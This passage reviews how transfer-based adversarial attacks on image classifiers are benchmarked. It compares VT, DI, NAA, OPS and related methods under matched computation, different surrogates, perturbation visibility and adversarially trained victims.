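I-FGSM computes one gradient per step. VT, the technique behind VMI, computes 20 at each step on randomly perturbed copies of the current image and uses them to correct the gradient. Over the 100 steps of TA-Bench, VT computes about 2,000 gradients per image and I-FGSM computes 100. If VT transfers better, its correction may be the reason, but averaging gradients over many copies might have been enough to produce the gain.

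A matched comparison allows the baseline 20 gradients per step as well. Plain I-FGSM can't use them, because computing the gradient 20 times at the same image gives the same answer 20 times. Li and colleagues therefore added random noise to the baseline, which then steps along the sign of

g = (1/20) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(xₜ + uₖ), y)

where u₁ to u₂₀ are noise images with values between −ε and ε. This attack does nothing more sophisticated than average.

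Li and colleagues built similar baselines for two other methods. IR changes the loss to reduce interactions between different parts of the perturbation, and its baseline averages gradients over copies with random patches of the perturbation removed. TAIG replaces the ordinary gradient with integrated gradients, a technique for explaining a network's decisions, and its baseline averages gradients over copies with rescaled pixel values and added noise. All three baselines transferred better than the published methods they were matched to, under both maximum-norm and Euclidean limits. The paper concludes that these methods may be effective because of augmentation and averaging.

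For VT, the algebra points the same way. As Wang and colleagues write the method, the correction is the average gradient at the neighbouring images minus the gradient at the current image. The attack adds this to the current gradient:

∇L(xₜ) + [average of ∇L at the neighbours − ∇L(xₜ)] = average of ∇L at the neighbours

The current gradient cancels, which leaves the same average that the baseline uses. (In code that takes the correction from the previous step, the terms would cancel only approximately.)

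A comparison with equal computation can still be unfair if the number of steps suits one attack better than another. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that three momentum-based attacks converged within ten steps and that further steps sometimes made them transfer less well. Such attacks could therefore look weaker than they are at 100 steps. They recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps so that readers can compare each attack at its best.

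### A stronger back-end at the same cost

Li and colleagues also searched for the best combination of existing augmentations and optimisers. In the best one they found, each step adds noise to the image, removes a random half of the perturbation's patches, resizes and pads the image as DI does, and shifts it by up to three pixels. The attack then updates the image with a variant of momentum. It computes the gradient on one altered copy per step, so it needs 100 gradients per image, the same number as I-FGSM.

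This is probably the cleanest measurement of progress over a PGD-like attack. The combination lowered the victims' mean accuracy from 91.58% to 42.42%. Noise alone lowered it only to 89.32% and momentum alone to 87.64%, so most of the gain must come from the other changes or from combining the changes. More augmentation doesn't always strengthen the attack. Adding random scaling raised accuracy to 43.12%, and Admix, which mixes in a little of another image, raised it to 44.11%.

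The researchers chose the combination based on its results on the ten main models, which could have inflated its success rate on them. But on the 15 additional victim models, it succeeded 47.35% of the time, compared with 6.64% for I-FGSM.

The stronger back-end also changes the value of other methods. NAA, for example, estimates how much each neuron in a middle layer contributes to the surrogate's output and then suppresses the important ones. With I-FGSM as the back-end, it lowered mean accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65%, more than any other gradient method tested on all ten surrogates. With the stronger back-end, accuracy was 42.60% with NAA and 42.42% without it. The table shows this as success rates, along with three other attacks on a model's internal features:

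| Method added (average success rate in %) | I-FGSM back-end | Stronger back-end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.42 | 57.58 |
| TAP | 8.75 | 48.46 |
| FIA | 19.93 | 45.86 |
| ILA++ | 20.15 | 58.50 |
| NAA | 27.35 | 57.40 |

NAA's advantage of 18.9 points disappears, and FIA goes from a gain of 11.5 points to a loss of 11.7. The likely reason is that the random augmentations already remove much of the overfitting that NAA was designed to remove. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Li and colleagues tuned these methods separately for each back-end on images outside the test set. The attacks also had room to improve, since more than 40% of images failed to fool the victims.

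The same thing happened at a budget of 16/255. NAA raised the success rate of I-FGSM from 16.29% to 55.33% but barely changed that of the stronger back-end, which went from 77.27% to 77.07%. ILA, a simpler relative of ILA++, still gained 5 points at this budget, so working on internal features isn't always redundant.

A weak back-end can also hide the benefit of a useful method, as I-FGSM did for LinBP and SE, two of the best attacks in the benchmark. When Li and colleagues added LinBP to I-FGSM on a ConvNeXt-B surrogate, the success rate fell slightly, from 11.68% to 10.95%. With the stronger back-end, LinBP raised it from 66.36% to 81.19%. SE gained 18 points on DeiT-B with the stronger back-end but only about 1 point with I-FGSM.

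These gains depend heavily on the surrogate, so a claim that LinBP "improves transfer" is incomplete without specifying the surrogate. On EfficientNetV2-M, for example, LinBP lowered the success rate of the stronger back-end from 47.02% to 9.90%.

Equal computation is harder to define for generation-based attacks. Training the generator takes a lot of compute, but the trained generator then produces each perturbation in a single pass, without gradients. Li and colleagues compared the finished images. With a ResNet-152 surrogate, the best generator, GAPF, averaged a 47.09% success rate, compared with 68.86% for the stronger back-end. GAPF was ahead by about 1 point on VGG-19, so tests on older CNNs alone could have made it look competitive.

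### Comparing an attack with its closest relatives

Researchers often evaluate a new attack A by comparing the combination of A and an older attack B with B alone. Zhao and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether A is better than B. Adding A to B will often help even if A is the weaker attack. For example, the paper that introduced Admix compared Admix plus scaling with scaling alone, although both are ways of augmenting the image.

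The study checked whether the original papers for 23 attacks directly compared them with other attacks. Thirteen papers had no comparison with an attack of the same type, and eight of these had none with any other attack in the study. Some of the thirteen attacks, but not most, were the first of their type and so had no similar attack to be compared with.

Augmentation attacks also differ in how many altered copies of the image they use per step. DI and the translation attack TI use one by default, while the scaling attack SI, VT and Admix use several. When Zhao and colleagues gave all five the same number of copies, DI transferred best, although it is the oldest or nearly the oldest. TI often came second, and Admix, the newest, did badly. The order was much the same with one, five or 20 copies.

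Comparing their results with those of the 2026 benchmark, which uses each attack's default settings, shows the effect of giving every attack the same number of copies. Both columns use a ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and only ordinary black-box victims.

| Attack (average success rate in %) | Zhao and colleagues, five copies each | Wang and colleagues, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| PGD or I-FGSM | 54.3 | 19.6 |
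| DI | 76.2 | 50.9 |
| VT | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| SI | 67.7 | 48.5 |
| Admix | 62.5 | 61.1 |

DI leads Admix by 14 points in one column and trails it by 10 in the other. The columns also differ in victims, number of steps and use of momentum, so the number of copies may not explain the whole reversal. But another result from Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. DEM, which averages the gradients of several DI-like copies, reached 76.4% on the same victims, well ahead of Admix.

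Zhao and colleagues explain DI's success by the variety of images it produces. They measured how much each augmentation changes the surrogate's highest logit and found the highest value for DI (0.23) and the lowest for Admix (−0.035). This explanation is weak because TI's value (0.0017) is less than a hundredth of DI's, yet TI averaged 72.6% on the four victims, only 3.6 points less than DI.

The updated study, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), again finds that DI outperforms all similar later attacks among the 23 it covers. But newer attacks in the 2026 benchmark, such as OPS (described below), are stronger than any in the original comparison, so augmentation attacks have improved since DI.

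### Are the better attacks just more visible?

Two attacks with the same budget can change an image by different amounts, so Zhao and colleagues compared the attacks on several measures of visibility. On one of them, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), all 23 transfer attacks scored lower than PGD, which means their perturbations were larger and, by this measure, more visible.

The differences are easier to interpret as a root-mean-square change per pixel value:

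typical change = 255 × 10^(−PSNR/20)

| Attack | PSNR | Typical change, out of a maximum of 16 | Average success on four ordinary victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 10.0 | 54.3 |
| DI | 28.0 | 10.2 | 76.2 |
| NAA | 26.6 | 11.9 | 83.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 24.9 | 14.6 | 62.8 |
| CDA (trained generator) | 24.2 | 15.7 | 94.6 |

MI-FGSM gains 8.5 points over PGD, but its perturbations are almost 50% larger, which may account for some or all of the gain. DI gains 22 points with perturbations barely larger than PGD's, so they must point in directions that work on more models.

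A small perturbation can still be easy to see if it forms a conspicuous pattern. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, with higher scores meaning a more visible change. DI and PGD scored nearly the same (0.176 and 0.175), while MI-FGSM scored 0.290 and CDA 0.337. On FID, which compares whole sets of images, DI's images were about twice as far from the originals as PGD's. All these attacks are therefore more visible than PGD by at least one measure, but for DI the difference is small on most measures.

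### VMI and OPS in the 2026 benchmark

VMI is hard for later gradient-based attacks to beat. It averages 52.7% in Wang and colleagues' table, and ten of the 21 attacks listed after it score lower.

However, VMI isn't a fair comparison for all ten, because it averages many gradients per step. AI-FGTM needs only one gradient per step, so it should be compared with MI-FGSM, which also needs one. AI-FGTM also scores lower than MI-FGSM, averaging 36.3% compared with 38.3%. IE-FGSM computes two gradients per step, one at the current image and one at a point further ahead, and averages them. It scores 43.1%, which is well below VMI but above MI-FGSM, for a moderate increase in computation.

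The strongest attack in the benchmark is OPS, which applies random transformations and perturbations to the image before computing each gradient. The printed averages, which include the white-box surrogate, are 91.2% for OPS and 27.7% for I-FGSM. Without the surrogate, OPS averages 90.4% and I-FGSM 21.7% over the twelve black-box victims. Over the seven of these that have no defence, the averages are 96.5% and 19.6%.

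This comparison is not matched for computation. Wang and colleagues list OPS among the attacks that accumulate gradients over several transformed images, so it needs a multiple of the ten gradients that I-FGSM computes. They don't print the exact number and refer readers to their code library for each attack's settings. They acknowledge that many recent attacks improve transfer by using more computation, and they ask future papers to report how much they use.

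Extra computation is unlikely to explain all of OPS's lead, because other attacks in the benchmark also average many gradients and fall well short of it. DEM averages 68.1% over all 13 models, and MEF, the best gradient-based attack, averages 77.5%. But the table doesn't list gradient counts, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 14-point gap between MEF and OPS comes from a better method. A useful test would give DI or the TA-Bench back-end as many copies per step as OPS uses.

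OPS also loses its lead when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In Wang and colleagues' targeted tests, which run for 300 steps, it succeeded on 19.7% of images against VGG-16 and 13.0% against ViT. L2T, which learns which transformations to combine at each step, reached 80.5% and 41.5%. Against the adversarially trained victim, however, OPS succeeded on 45.2% of images and L2T on almost none.

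### When the ranking changes with the victim

A fair comparison on one set of victims may not hold on another. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, for example, LinBP fooled VGG-16 more often than SGM did (87.7% against 73.2%), but SGM was ahead on PiT (33.5% against 22.7%) and Swin (41.9% against 37.2%). An even larger reversal appears when Zhao and colleagues compare PGD and DI with RFA, which here attacks a ResNet-50 adversarially trained under the maximum norm:

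| Victim (success rate in %) | PGD | DI | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.7 | 99.1 | 68.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6 | 99.0 | 77.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 69.8 | 66.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 21.2 | 36.9 | 73.3 |

RFA appears weaker than PGD on VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, but on ViT it beats PGD by 52 points and DI by 36. Testing only on CNNs would have led to rejecting the attack that works best of the three on the transformer.

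Defences can reverse the ranking in PGD's favour. Against NRP, a network that tries to remove the perturbation before classification, the generator CDA succeeded on only 3.9% of images, while PGD succeeded on 78.9%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that NRP's training prepared it for smooth perturbations like CDA's but not for PGD's fine-grained noise.

This result may not hold more widely. PGD fooled two simpler defences on 100% of images, which suggests that the classifier behind them was the ResNet-50 surrogate itself. If the same was true of NRP, PGD had a white-box advantage. The order was reversed in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, where the same generator fooled NRP on 70.8% of images and I-FGSM did so on only 42.3%.

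### Input diversity on a robust surrogate

The best attack also depends on how the surrogate was trained. In the tests of Jiang and Chen, DI helped an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate but lowered the average success rate of an adversarially trained one from 76.0% to 65.7%. The loss occurred on all four victims:

| Victim (success rate in %, robust surrogate) | MI-FGSM | With DI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
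| Inception-v3 | 86.0 | 80.9 | −5.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3 | 75.5 | −6.8 |
| Swin-B | 68.6 | 55.5 | −13.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 66.9 | 50.7 | −16.2 |

A second robust surrogate started at 82.1% and lost 7.5 points with DI. Even with DI, 65.7% from a robust surrogate is still better than the 58.6% from the ordinary ResNet-50. But someone who leaves DI on by default will overestimate the victim's resistance to an attacker with a robust surrogate.

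Jiang and Chen explain the reversal as a trade-off between bias and variance. Resizing the image moves the gradient away from the one at the original image, which is a drawback on any surrogate, but random resizing also averages out some of the gradient's noise. This is worthwhile on an ordinary network, whose gradient is noisy, but a robust network's gradient is already fairly steady, so resizing adds bias with little benefit. Consistent with this, they found that resizing has about four times as large an effect as the shift caused by padding. They measured both bias and variance directly but present the explanation only as a candidate, partly because their mathematical model describes the real gradients poorly.

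The reversal is weaker on small images. On CIFAR-10, two robust surrogates lost 8.4 and 7.1 points when DI acted at every step. The ordinary surrogate gained 0.5 points at that setting and 3.9 when DI acted at 40% of steps, so a test at one setting could have missed the benefit. On CIFAR-100, the effect was within 1.5 points of zero, and the robust surrogates didn't show the expected loss.

They also propose deciding whether to use DI by testing how steady the surrogate's gradient is. They recorded the test's predictions for seven new ImageNet surrogates before running the attacks, and it correctly predicted whether DI would help or hurt. On CIFAR-100, it was right for only three of seven surrogates. They found no advantage over checking whether the surrogate had been adversarially trained, which is easier when that information is available.

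### Adversarially trained victims

Newer attacks lose most of their advantage over PGD when the victim is adversarially trained. Zhao and colleagues provide unusually clear evidence of this because they also report each victim's accuracy on unaltered images. Their two victims trained under the maximum norm, called AT and FD here, misclassified 22.2% and 18.6% of the images before any attack.

| Attack from a ResNet-50 (success rate in %) | Four ordinary victims | AT | FD |
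|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.3 | 22.2 | 18.6 |
| PGD | 54.3 | 22.1 | 18.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 62.8 | 22.6 | 18.9 |
| DI | 76.2 | 22.9 | 19.5 |
| NAA | 83.0 | 24.8 | 21.3 |
| CDA | 94.6 | 26.0 | 22.6 |
| RFA, adversarially trained surrogate | 71.4 | 62.0 | 53.4 |

PGD adds no errors on average, and DI adds less than one point on either model. CDA leads PGD by 40 points on the ordinary victims but by only 4 on AT and FD. RFA is the clear exception, probably because its surrogate had the same kind of training as the victims.

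TA-Bench reports similar results for three newer robust models, a ConvNeXt, a Swin and a ViT. Averaged over all ten surrogates, I-FGSM fooled them on 3.75% of images and the stronger back-end on 5.28%. Changing the back-end added 1.5 points here, compared with 49 points on ordinary victims. Some of these errors may also be clean errors, which Li and colleagues don't report separately for the robust models.

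The best surrogate also depends on whether the victim is robust. With the stronger back-end, MoreBayesian beat RFA by 16 points on ordinary victims, but RFA did better on the three robust models, with a success rate of 13.63% compared with 7.03% for MoreBayesian. Even with this best result, the robust models still classified more than 86% of the adversarial images correctly.

Some attacks in the 2026 benchmark do better against its adversarially trained model. OPS succeeded on 60.9% of images and DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate, on 70.8%, compared with 39.7% for I-FGSM. If I-FGSM caused almost no errors itself, like PGD in the tests of Zhao and colleagues, then OPS fooled the model on about a third of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly, and DRA on about half. Those gains are substantial, and OPS achieved its gain with an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate. But OPS led I-FGSM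 by only 21 points on this model, compared with 83 points on the undefended ViT.
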